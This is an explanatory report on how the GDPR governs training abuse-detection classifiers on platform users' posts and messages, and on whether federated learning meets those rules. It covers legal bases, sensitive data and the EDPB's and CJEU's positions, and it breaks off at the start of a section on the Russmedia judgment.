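# GDPR rules on training content-moderation classifiers, and whether federated learning satisfies them

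## Background: moderation classifiers, the GDPR and federated learning

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and images that break the law or a platform's own rules, and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms do much of the finding with moderation classifiers, machine-learning models that score a piece of content for one kind of harm, such as abuse or hate speech. Training a classifier takes thousands of examples, and the platform's own users are the obvious source. In the European Union (EU), using their content brings the training under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed what organisations may do with information about people since 2018.

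The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law on how platforms must handle illegal content, users' notices about it and complaints about moderation decisions. It applies alongside the GDPR and does not change GDPR duties.

Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so the platform never gathers their posts and messages into one training set. Its promoters often present it as the way to comply with the GDPR. This report uses the example of a platform with one million users in the EU that wants a classifier for abuse in public posts and direct messages. The platform can train the classifier centrally, on a dataset gathered on its own servers, or federatedly, on its users' phones and computers.

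### How a moderation classifier is made

The platform first collects content, typically a mix of ordinary posts and posts that users have reported, and people label each item as abusive or not. Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation*, took their main dataset from earlier researchers, who had paid crowdworkers to sort about 100,000 tweets into abusive, hateful, normal and spam. They dropped the spam and merged the abusive and hateful tweets into a single "harmful" class, 37.4% of the roughly 86,000 tweets that remained. Earlier studies estimated that about 8% of tweets on Twitter at large were harmful. Training sets often contain a much higher share of abuse than the platform does, because a model trained on few abusive examples learns little about them.

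The labels are human judgements, and what counts as harmful varies between datasets. Another dataset that Leonidou and colleagues used consisted of sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets, and they counted the sarcastic ones as harmful, which few platforms' rules would do.

In training, the model reads an item, produces a score, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine the score) to bring the score closer to the human label. It does this over the whole dataset, usually several times. The builders hold back some of the labelled items for testing. Leonidou and colleagues held back a tenth, and set the share of harmful tweets in that test set at 8% to match the platform.

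A classifier flags an item when its score passes a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that the classifier flags. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

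Headline figures for these measures can mislead. In one test, Leonidou and colleagues reported precision and recall of 95%, averaged over harmful and normal tweets in proportion to their numbers. On the harmful tweets alone, the same classifier had a precision of 82% and a recall of 50%, so it missed half the abuse. Raising the harmful share of the training data from 10% to 50% increased recall on harmful tweets to 77% but reduced precision to 40%. In a batch of 10,000 posts, 800 of them abusive, the classifier trained on 10% harmful tweets would catch 400 abusive posts and wrongly flag about 90 harmless ones. The classifier trained on 50% would catch about 620 and wrongly flag more than 900. AUC rose from 74% to 83% with the same change, even though the number of wrongly flagged posts grew tenfold.

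Once the model is good enough, the platform runs it on new content and decides whether a high score leads to removal, reduced visibility or human review. Slang and the targets of abuse change, so the platform has to keep collecting and labelling new posts and retraining the model. For data protection purposes, training on people's posts is therefore an ongoing activity with no obvious end date.

### What the GDPR covers

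The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies to any automated processing of personal data. Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if a name, an online identifier, location data or some feature of their social or cultural identity can single them out, even indirectly.

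A post nearly always meets that test for its author. The platform links it to an account with a username and usually an email address, and the text relates to the author because it records what they think, where they were or whom they argued with. Deleting the username from the training copy changes little. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* treats de-identified, encrypted or pseudonymised information as personal data if it can be used to re-identify the person. A platform that keeps the original post can match the copy to it immediately, and if the post is public, anyone with a search engine can often do the same.

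The post is also personal data for the people it mentions. "Marta from the pharmacy is a drunk" relates to Marta, who may have no account and has never seen the platform's terms. Abuse usually has a target, so a dataset of abusive posts is likely to contain personal data about many people in her position. A direct message is also personal data about its recipient. A "hate speech" label is personal data about the post's author, whether or not the label is right. Some posts are exceptions, such as a stock insult that thousands of people have posted and that no longer has any link to an account, but no platform could count on a whole training set of those.

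"Processing" is an equally broad term. Article 4(2) covers any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, alteration, consultation, use and erasure, so every stage of building a classifier is processing. The definition applies wherever the operation happens and whether or not the data are transferred. The Regulation exempts what a private person does in a purely personal or household activity, such as rereading old messages on a phone. That exemption seems very unlikely to cover a platform's training code running on the same phone for the platform's purposes.

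The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or with others, and is responsible for compliance. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the platform is the controller, and its processors are the contractor whose staff label posts on its instructions and the cloud company that stores the dataset for it. Controller status does not depend on who owns the hardware, which matters when processing runs on users' phones. Article 3 extends the GDPR to companies outside the EU that offer services, free or paid, to people in the EU.

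Article 5 of the Regulation lists the principles that every controller must follow.

| Principle | The controller's duty | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal basis, treat people fairly, and tell them what happens to their data | Tell users that their posts and messages train a classifier |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and do not reuse them in incompatible ways | Justify training as a use of posts that people wrote for other people to read |
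| Data minimisation | Use only the data that the purpose requires | Work out how many posts, and which details about each, the classifier needs |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and fix errors promptly | Correct labels that wrongly mark a post as abusive |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires | Set a date for deleting the training copies |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Guard data against unauthorised access, loss and damage | Secure the dataset, and any device or model that holds personal data |
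| Accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance with all the other principles | Keep the records and test results that prove it |

Lawfulness means that the platform needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, most likely consent or legitimate interest. Article 9 sets stricter rules for data that reveal matters such as religion, health or political opinion, all of which people write about online. Minimisation is the principle that most directly favours training on devices. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data-protection authorities agree common guidance, describes it in *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR?* as a test of whether the data are necessary and proportionate for the purpose. A design that reaches the same result while exposing less data has a clear advantage under that test. Accountability makes federated learning harder to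 rely on, because the controller bears the burden of proof. A platform that uses federated learning to meet a duty must be able to show that the duty is met.

Each member state sets up an independent supervisory authority to enforce the GDPR. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with a single lead authority, which the European Commission calls the "one-stop-shop" arrangement. The lead is normally the authority of the country where the company has its central administration in the EU, and it cooperates with the authorities of the other countries concerned. Authorities can investigate, order changes and impose fines. Fines for breaching the Article 5 principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's *Data Protection Authority & you* explains that authorities can also take infringements to court. Their own decisions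 can be challenged in court too. Users can complain to an authority or sue for compensation.

The EU is negotiating whether to change the GDPR's definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to change Article 4(1) so that data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. That would have made it easier to argue that what a phone sends back in federated learning is not personal data. The member states' governments rejected the change and kept the existing definition in their joint position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. Their position would also ease the use of sensitive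 data for training AI models, subject to new safeguards. The European Parliament had not settled its own position then, and on 17 November the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The 2016 definition applies until the institutions agree on a text.

### Federated learning and the claim about it

Federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a model on users' devices instead of moving their data to a central server, as central training does. A server called the aggregator sends a starting model to a group of these devices, the clients. Each client trains the model on the data it holds and sends back a model update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters. The aggregator combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that out again. The cycle repeats for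 a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough. Google has used the method to train next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard.

The argument that federated learning complies with the GDPR is that the raw data never leave the device. Leonidou and colleagues write that for this reason the approach "complies, in theory, with the GDPR policies", but that "privacy leakages can still occur". Their conclusion omits "in theory" and describes federated learning together with differential privacy as a framework that complies with the GDPR. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. The paper reports a machine-learning experiment and contains no legal analysis, so it would be unfair to treat its conclusion as a legal opinion.

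Keeping the raw data on the device does not take training outside the GDPR, because the regulation's definition of processing covers training on a phone as well as in a data centre. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) states that decentralisation does not exempt a provider from data-protection law, and that processing on the device still needs a legal basis, transparency, minimisation and security. It lists the device, the updates and the trained model as places where personal data can appear in a federated system. According to the briefing, the controller must assess case by case whether the updates and the model contain personal data. Reconstructing someone's data from an update is difficult and may not be possible in most cases, but it cannot be ruled out.

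The same briefing also credits federated learning with benefits, including that a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's training data when there is no central store of it. A platform can therefore be right that federated learning reduces risk, but this does not establish that it satisfies the law.

For the platform with one million users, even the premise that raw data stays on users' devices holds only in part. The platform hosts the public posts, so they have already left their authors' devices. Federated training would avoid a separate training copy, and perhaps the need for staff to read and label it, but the platform would still hold the posts. The same is true of direct messages if the platform stores them in a form it can read. The premise is strongest if messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender's and recipient's phones then hold readable text. Central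 training would require some way to get the messages off those phones. Federated training would leave them there, but the platform's code would have to read messages on the user's phone that the platform could not otherwise read, including some that other people wrote.

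## Choosing a legal basis for training on users' content

Wherever the training runs, the platform must choose one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR before it processes any posts. Two of them, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task, hardly fit a private company that wants an abuse filter. The other four are consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interest, and the law does not rank them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, whose final version dates from 10 November, caution against treating legitimate interest as a last resort or choosing it because it looks less demanding than the rest. The platform may rely on different bases for different data, and in the example it probably has to, because public posts and direct messages raise different problems.

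### Consent and contract

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Ticking "I accept the terms" at sign-up does not meet that standard. The platform would have to ask a separate question about training and leave the service unchanged for anyone who says no. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21, July 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that users must be able to refuse processing that the contract does not need without giving up the whole service. The case arose from a German competition authority's order against Facebook, which was combining its users' data with data about them from other websites and apps.

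For a moderation classifier, consent also distorts the training set, because people who write abuse have little reason to volunteer it. Suppose 8% of posts are abusive, and 20% of ordinary authors agree to training but only 5% of abusive authors do. Abusive posts then make up about 2% of the usable data, and the platform loses most of the examples it needs. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so the author of "Marta from the pharmacy is a drunk" cannot agree on Marta's behalf.

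The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data it is. A platform could argue that its users signed up for a moderated service and that moderation needs a classifier. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. It is not enough that the terms mention the processing or that the company finds it useful. Training on a particular user's posts very likely fails this test, because the platform could leave out everything that user wrote and still give them the same moderated service. If it left out everyone's posts there would be no classifier, but the test applies to each person's contract separately, and no single person's posts are indispensable. Marta has no contract with the platform, so this basis does not cover her data.

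Using a service does not count as consent under the GDPR, and a provider that relies on users' acceptance of its terms to train on their content must meet the strict standard of the contract basis. DOT Europe (2025), a Brussels trade association for internet companies, says that most moderation decisions enforce a provider's terms and conditions, "which the user has consented to by using the service". That is a fair description of moderators' work, but DOT Europe was discussing automated decisions, and its point does not supply a legal basis for training.

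### When the law requires detection

A platform may also process personal data where it needs to do so to comply with a legal obligation. The DSA contains no general duty to search for illegal content that a platform could rely on here. Article 8 of the DSA rules out general obligations to monitor what users store or send, or to seek out illegal activity. Article 7 does not require platforms to search either, but it protects those that do so voluntarily. A hosting service is normally not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, and it does not lose this exemption merely because it searches for such content in good faith and with due care.

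The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), in their draft version, describe legitimate interest as the most suitable basis for voluntary detection, since no law obliges a platform to carry it out. Legal obligation applies only where a particular EU or national law requires the provider to find or act on particular content. One of the draft's examples is copyright law, which requires a service that gives the public access to large amounts of protected work to make best efforts to keep specific works off its site once the rights-holders have notified it. Another is a person's request to erase data that someone else posted unlawfully, since the platform may have to find the data before it can decide on the request.

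Such a law has to be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects, and the processing must go no further than compliance requires. The DSA obliges every hosting service to accept notices about illegal content, so the platform may read the notice and the post it concerns. But it can decide on the notice without copying the post into a training set. The EDPB also cites a DSA recital (an explanatory passage) under which the act gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

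The closest case is Article 28 of the DSA, which requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that this duty can supply a legal basis if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. A service for teenagers could try to use this duty to justify a classifier that detects adults' sexual approaches to children. The duty is much less closely connected to a general abuse classifier on a general platform. Another DSA duty, to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content, applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not apply to the platform in the example, which has one million.

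### Legitimate interest and the argument over errors

That leaves legitimate interest as the usual basis for voluntary detection, and few respondents to the EDPB's consultation on the draft disputed this. The EDPB (2026) counted 33 replies, including 18 from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Respondents disagreed about how strictly to apply the basis. The NGOs wanted tougher standards, particularly on profiling and children, and clear limits on surveillance technology.

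DOT Europe welcomed the choice of legitimate interest in the EDPB's draft but objected to the draft's tone. The EDPB had observed that some detection technologies have rather high error rates, and that even a low rate produces many mistakes on a large service. DOT Europe feared that under so strict an approach, even minor errors could be used as evidence that a platform's processing was unlawful. It also said that the remark on error rates reflected current technology, which would improve, and asked the EDPB to treat accuracy as one factor in the legitimate-interest assessment.

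The association has a point, because accuracy differs between classifiers and a platform can measure the accuracy of its own. But the results will not always help the platform, as the false alarms from Leonidou and colleagues' classifiers show.

The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026. The draft had advised avoiding personal data as far as possible in detection and training. According to the EDPB's consultation report, the final version acknowledges that finding illegal content often requires personal data, and a new paragraph clarifies the legal basis for voluntary investigations. A platform that documents its choice of legal basis should cite that paragraph, not the draft.

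### The three-step test applied to public posts

A platform can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis only if it identifies such an interest, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and checks that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. It must carry out and record this assessment before it starts processing. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data-protection authority, applies this three-part test to artificial-intelligence models.

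An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The opinion's examples include a chatbot that assists users, better threat detection in an information system and, in paragraph 69, a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour. A fraud detector is similar to an abuse classifier, since both learn from what users do to protect other users. In its draft guidelines on the DSA, the EDPB called detecting illegal content to protect a service's users a clearly legitimate interest.

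The platform still has to state its own interest narrowly, for example as "finding public posts that threaten or harass other users, so that moderators can review them". "Improving our services" is too vague to show what the training is for. The platform should also avoid presenting the classifier as a tool for the police. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business.

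Necessity is where many platforms will have the most work to do. The processing has to serve the interest, and no less intrusive method may reasonably serve it just as well. If one does, the EDPB says, the platform may not use legitimate interest at all, however good its aim. For an abuse classifier there are several rivals to consider:

- datasets that researchers have already collected and labelled, such as the tweets that Leonidou and colleagues used
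- synthetic posts, written by people or by a language model to imitate abuse
- a general-purpose language model that scores posts against a written policy, with no training on the platform's users
- federated training, which the platform has to weigh if it prefers the central kind

General-purpose models now read text so well that they are a serious alternative to training on users' posts. The platform can justify the training only by comparing the two options. It would label a modest sample of its own posts and measure how much of the abuse each option finds and how many false alarms it raises. If the ready-made model does as well as one trained on users' posts, the case for training on them fails. If it misses the slang and in-jokes that people on this platform use to abuse each other, the platform has evidence that the training is needed. The word "reasonably" probably leaves some room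 for considering cost as well, though a platform would be unwise to rely on that alone.

Necessity also limits how many posts a platform can train on. If a million users each write two posts a day, the platform collects 730 million posts a year. A training set the size of the one Leonidou and colleagues used, about 86,000 items, would take one post in roughly 8,500. The platform can find out how many posts it needs by training on 10,000, then 20,000, then 40,000, and stopping when precision and recall no longer improve. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft, recommend precise collection criteria, filters that keep out certain kinds of data, and pseudonymisation after collection. They concern developers who collect data from other organisations' websites, but the same measures work for platforms that use their own users' posts.

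The balancing test is the least predictable condition. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, it depends on the nature of the data, how the processing could affect people, and whether they could reasonably expect it. Circumstances relevant to those expectations include whether the data were public, the person's relationship with the controller, the service's privacy settings and what the controller told people. Most of these favour a platform that uses its own adult users' public posts, because those users chose to publish, have accounts and can read a notice. The DSA also obliges platforms to explain in their terms how they moderate, including by automated means. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that what legislation requires of companies shapes what people can reasonably expect of them. But people who expect a platform to moderate posts may not expect it to train on them,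 so the notice has to mention training.

In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. It doubted that this interest could override those of Facebook's users, particularly children, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and their inability to reasonably expect it. Much of the data came from people's activity on other websites and apps, and using that data is far more intrusive than using what they published on the platform itself.

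The Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled on a case closer to the example on 23 May 2025. It refused a request by a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia to stop Meta from training AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. On a summary examination, the court accepted Meta's legitimate interest and saw no equally effective but less intrusive method. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had told users about its plans, and that users could object or make their posts private.

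The case for training an abuse classifier is stronger than the one Meta made in Cologne for training its generative models, because the classifier protects the people whose posts it learns from and produces a score rather than text. The Cologne ruling is a limited precedent, however, because it came from one national court in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and does not bind courts in other member states.

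If the balancing test goes against the platform, extra safeguards can change the result. The EDPB does not count measures that the GDPR already requires, such as securing the dataset and telling users about the training. Excluding accounts that the platform knows belong to minors could count. So could an opt-out that asks for no reasons, because the statutory right to object is narrower. Marta will never see the notice or the opt-out, but replacing the names of private individuals before anyone labels the posts would help her. With measures like these, legitimate interest is probably a valid legal basis for training on adults' public posts.

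### The same test applied to direct messages

Training on direct messages is harder to justify under all three conditions. The platform still has a lawful and real interest in protecting someone who receives threats. But the EDPB called the interest in detecting illegal content clearly legitimate "in particular" where the content can spread to the public through an online platform. A message to one person does not spread that way, so the platform cannot cite harm to a wider audience.

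Necessity is harder to show because less intrusive sources of training data exist. The platform can train on public posts and on messages that recipients have reported. Someone who reports a threat has chosen to show it to the moderators, and reported messages contain a high share of abuse. But few of them are friendly, and a classifier trained on very little friendly private conversation may flag the rude jokes that close friends exchange. The platform could fill part of the gap with public replies between people who follow each other. It would have an argument for using ordinary, unreported messages only if it could show that a classifier trained on all of these sources still performed markedly worse on messages.

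Even then, the balance would probably go against the platform. People in a private conversation chose who would see their messages, and most would be very surprised to learn that a contractor's staff were reading and labelling them. Private messages are also more likely than public posts to mention illness, sex or money troubles. Federated training would help the platform's case because the contractor's staff would no longer read the messages, but the platform's code would still process them in a way that neither person expected.

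Legitimate interest may not be available to the platform. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications separately from the GDPR. Wünschelbaum, citing the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Inteligo Media* (C-654/23), explains that the GDPR's own legal bases are unavailable where the Directive's special rules cover the processing. A platform that needs consent under the ePrivacy rules therefore cannot use legitimate interest instead. Legitimate interest is plausible for messages that a recipient has reported, but for other messages the realistic choices are to get consent from the people in the conversation or not to train on them.

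### Content that is harmful but legal

Article 7 of the DSA and the EDPB's reasoning about it concern illegal content, which the DSA defines as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Much of what a platform calls abuse is legal. The law also differs between member states, so a personal insult can be a crime in Germany and lawful elsewhere in the EU. A classifier trained on one set of labels for the whole EU will not reflect these differences.

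A platform cannot rely on legal obligation for lawful content, because no law requires it to remove that content. Legitimate interest remains possible. The interest must be lawful, but the content the platform wants to find need not be unlawful, and keeping users from being driven off a service is an ordinary business aim. However, that aim weighs less than stopping crime, and the freedom of expression of the people who posted the content weighs more when they have done nothing illegal. A platform that counted sarcasm as harmful, as Leonidou and colleagues did in one dataset, would struggle to explain what interest it was pursuing, let alone why that interest outweighed those of the people it labelled.

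A platform can strengthen its position by having labellers mark threats, incitement to hatred and merely offensive remarks separately. It can then assess each category individually and drop one without retraining on a new dataset. If labellers mark everything as "harmful", the platform has to defend all the categories together, including the weakest.

### Reusing posts that people wrote for another purpose

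Even if the platform passes the three-step test, the principle of purpose limitation may prevent it from using posts it already holds. This depends on what it told people when they posted. If someone posts after a clear notice that public posts train safety classifiers, training is one of the original purposes. For posts from before the notice, training is a further purpose. Unless the person has consented or a law specifically allows the reuse, the platform must use the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR to judge whether that purpose is compatible with the original one.

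| Consideration in Article 6(4) | Older public posts | Older direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and the new purpose | Close: the platform was already hosting and moderating the posts | Weak: the platform was delivering a message to one person |
| Context, including the relationship with the user | Public, on a service whose terms promise moderation | Private, between people who expected confidentiality |
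| Nature of the data | Sometimes sensitive, or evidence of an offence | More often sensitive |
| Possible consequences | Staff read and label posts that anyone could already see | Staff read messages that nobody else was meant to see |
| Safeguards | Removal of names, small samples, early deletion | The same, or training on the device |

Training a classifier on older public posts is arguably compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, but the case is weak for older messages. Training on the user's device may count as a safeguard, but it is still processing for a new purpose.

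The CJEU considered a comparable reuse in *Digi* (C-77/21, October 2022). After a technical fault, a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database and kept the copy after finishing the tests. The Court saw a real link between fixing errors and serving subscribers, so the reuse could be compatible with the original purpose. But keeping the copy for longer than the tests required breached the storage limitation principle. A training set is also a copy made for a technical job, and it is easy to forget to delete.

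Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible reuse needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the original collection. A platform would do better not to rely on this, because it probably collected the posts under its contract with users, and that legal basis does not cover training. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding. Doing both the compatibility assessment and the three-step test takes little extra work, because they draw on much the same facts.

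### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, except where another law requires consent. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people would gain an unconditional right to object (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

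The proposal would add an exception for sensitive (special-category) data that end up in a training set even though the developer tried to keep them out. It would also move the rules on accessing personal data on phones and computers from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR, and allow some access without consent for purposes such as security.

The AI article would change little for public posts, since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis for training and the platform would still have to show that the processing is necessary. It would give the platform some protection if an authority or court took a stricter view. It would not help with direct messages where the ePrivacy rules require consent.

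The EDPB objected most strongly to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which data would count as personal only if the organisation holding them could reasonably identify the person. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the CJEU's case law and would weaken protection. The change would have been most useful to an outside company that ran the aggregator in a federated system and saw only model updates without names. The platform runs the accounts and the app that sends the updates, so it would often be able to link an update to a user.

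White reports that when the member states rejected that change, they added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the amendment as a clarification of the term. The member states' position is friendlier to AI developers. Rudl, a journalist at netzpolitik.org, sums it up in the title *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), "more AI training, less data protection", and expects controversy.

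The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission will next negotiate a common text in the trilogue. A platform that starts training in the meantime needs an assessment that holds up under the current Article 6. Most of that assessment would still be useful if the Commission's AI article became law, because the article would keep both the necessity condition and the balancing test.

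## Handling sensitive and criminal-offence data in the training set

A platform that has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR must also satisfy Articles 9 and 10 before it trains on posts containing sensitive or criminal-offence data. This applies even if the platform passes the three-step test for legitimate interest. Article 9 forbids processing special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and Article 10 separately restricts the processing of data about criminal offences.

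Abusive posts contain a lot of special-category data because abuse often targets religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality. "Go back to your mosque, Yusuf" discloses Yusuf's religion to anyone who knows which Yusuf it means. Authors also disclose data about themselves. Someone who insults one party's voters every day before an election reveals their own politics. "Marta from the pharmacy is a drunk" arguably makes a claim about Marta's health, and a reply such as "she's just out of rehab" certainly does.

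### How broadly the Court reads Article 9

Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. The leading case on indirect disclosure is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could work out the couple's sexual orientation from that name, although a name is not sensitive in itself.

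The CJEU has held that Article 9 applies to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about someone, as the law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. A platform therefore cannot limit its checks to posts that state a person's religion or illness outright.

In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU added that the prohibition protects anyone the data concern, whether or not they use the network. It applies even if the information is false and even if the company was not looking for it. A malicious rumour that Yusuf has HIV is therefore health data about him, and the prohibition covers it even if the platform only wanted examples of abusive language.

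There must be some limit to what counts as sensitive data. A teenager who calls an opponent in a game "gay" as a general insult probably reveals nothing about the opponent's orientation, because no reader would take the word literally. Labellers reading thousands of short posts will often be unable to tell whether a remark is meant literally, so a cautious platform would treat doubtful cases as sensitive.

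### One sensitive post can taint a dataset

*Meta Platforms* also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set unless an exception covers every sensitive item in it.

A training set will almost always contain at least one post with sensitive data. Suppose only one post in 10,000 held such data, which is surely too low for abusive content. A random sample of 86,000 posts, the size of the set that Leonidou and colleagues used, would still have only about a one in 5,000 chance of containing none.

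The platform's best argument is that it can separate sensitive posts from the rest, because it selects posts from its own servers and can filter them before copying any into the training set. But scanning sensitive posts to remove them is itself processing, and the filter will miss some. If 5% of 86,000 posts were sensitive and the filter caught 95% of those, 215 would remain.

Filtering also removes the examples a hate-speech classifier most needs. A model trained without examples of abuse aimed at Muslims or disabled people will be worse at detecting it. The platform could replace those examples with invented posts about invented people, which contain no personal data if the writers do not copy real posts.

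### Consent, publication and public interest

Three of the ten exceptions could plausibly cover training on real posts. Most of the others concern areas such as employment law, medical care and legal claims. The legal-claims exception might let a platform keep a threatening post as evidence in a dispute, but it would not cover training a model on it.

Under Article 9(2)(a), authors could explicitly consent to the use of posts about their own depression or faith. But as with ordinary consent, abusive authors would rarely agree, and they could not consent for the people they abuse.

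The exception in Article 9(2)(e), for data that the person has "manifestly made public", is more useful, but the CJEU interpreted it strictly in *Meta Platforms*. The person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. If a service has privacy settings, its users must have chosen, with full knowledge of what the settings do, to let an unlimited number of people see the data. The Court was considering what people entered or clicked on other websites, but the same reasoning should apply to posts.

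An adult who picks "everyone" from a clear list of audiences and then writes about their own chemotherapy probably meets the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but someone who posts only to followers does not. The exception is doubtful when a post was public by default, particularly if the user never saw the setting. It is also harder to apply to information that readers infer, since someone who posts photographs of a church choir may not have meant to disclose their religion.

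If the exception applies, it can cover training as well as hosting. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU accepted that a search engine could rely on it for pages that other people had published, provided that the processing was otherwise lawful. The data subject could still object on grounds relating to their particular situation.

None of this permits the use of Marta's health data. *Meta Platforms* confines the exception to data that people make public about themselves, so it does not cover a neighbour's post about Marta's rehab. Marta has not published anything or given consent. Many victims named in an abuse dataset are in the same position, including victims who have accounts and accepted the platform's terms.

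Article 9(2)(g) allows the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, and protecting people from abuse seems to qualify. But the use must be based on EU or national law, so a platform cannot rely on its own view that its purpose is important. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. The DSA's protection for voluntary searches does not provide this basis, because it shields platforms from liability without authorising them to use sensitive data. A duty such as Article 28 of the DSA, on protecting minors, offers a stronger basis, but a platform would still have to show that the law requires this training and provides the safeguards. Any national law would need the same scrutiny, and it might not cover users in other member states.

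### The argument that the sensitive data are incidental

Some developers argue, based on *GC and Others*, that Article 9 should apply less strictly to sensitive data they never meant to collect. In that case, four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. Google argued that its search engine should be exempt from the rules on sensitive data, but the CJEU held that the rules apply to every kind of processing and every controller.

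But the Court said that a search engine must comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google was responsible for displaying links in response to a person's name, not for what other people's pages contained. In practice, its duty to check arose when someone asked for a link to be removed. The European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that the Court never said which exception Google had been using.

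The EDPB took up this reasoning in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, open for consultation from July to October 2026. It considers that the judgment can be relevant to "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning unwanted data that get through a developer's filters. It adds that this is not a general exemption from Articles 9 and 10, and that each controller must show that its own case meets four conditions.

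| EDPB condition | Classifier for threats in general | Classifier for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways | Weak: the platform chooses posts and trains a model for its own use | Equally weak |
| Sensitive data are incidental, with no intentional processing | Plausible if a filter has removed most of them | Fails: the platform seeks out attacks on religion, ethnicity and sexuality |
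| It is difficult or impossible to tell whether sensitive data are present | Doubtful: people read and label each post | Fails: the label itself often indicates sensitive content |
| Measures prevent the sensitive data from spreading | Achievable: the model produces a score, not text | Achievable, for the same reason |

Developers must use precise collection criteria and filters, delete sensitive items that get through as soon as they identify them, test the model's resistance to data-extraction attacks, and monitor its output. Monitoring is easier for a classifier because it outputs a score, which cannot reproduce a person's medical history. Deletion is a problem for a hate-speech project because the items it would have to delete are its training material.

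The guidelines do not directly cover the platform, because they concern generative AI and expressly leave aside an organisation's own data. A platform could apply their reasoning to a general threat classifier with good filters, but it would be arguing by analogy from a draft that itself relies on an analogy with search engines. The Digital Omnibus would provide a firmer rule for leftover sensitive data if it becomes law.

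### What Russmedia adds

A later judgment makes it harder for platforms to rely on the search-engine comparison. In *X v Russmedia Digital* (C-492/23), someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements.

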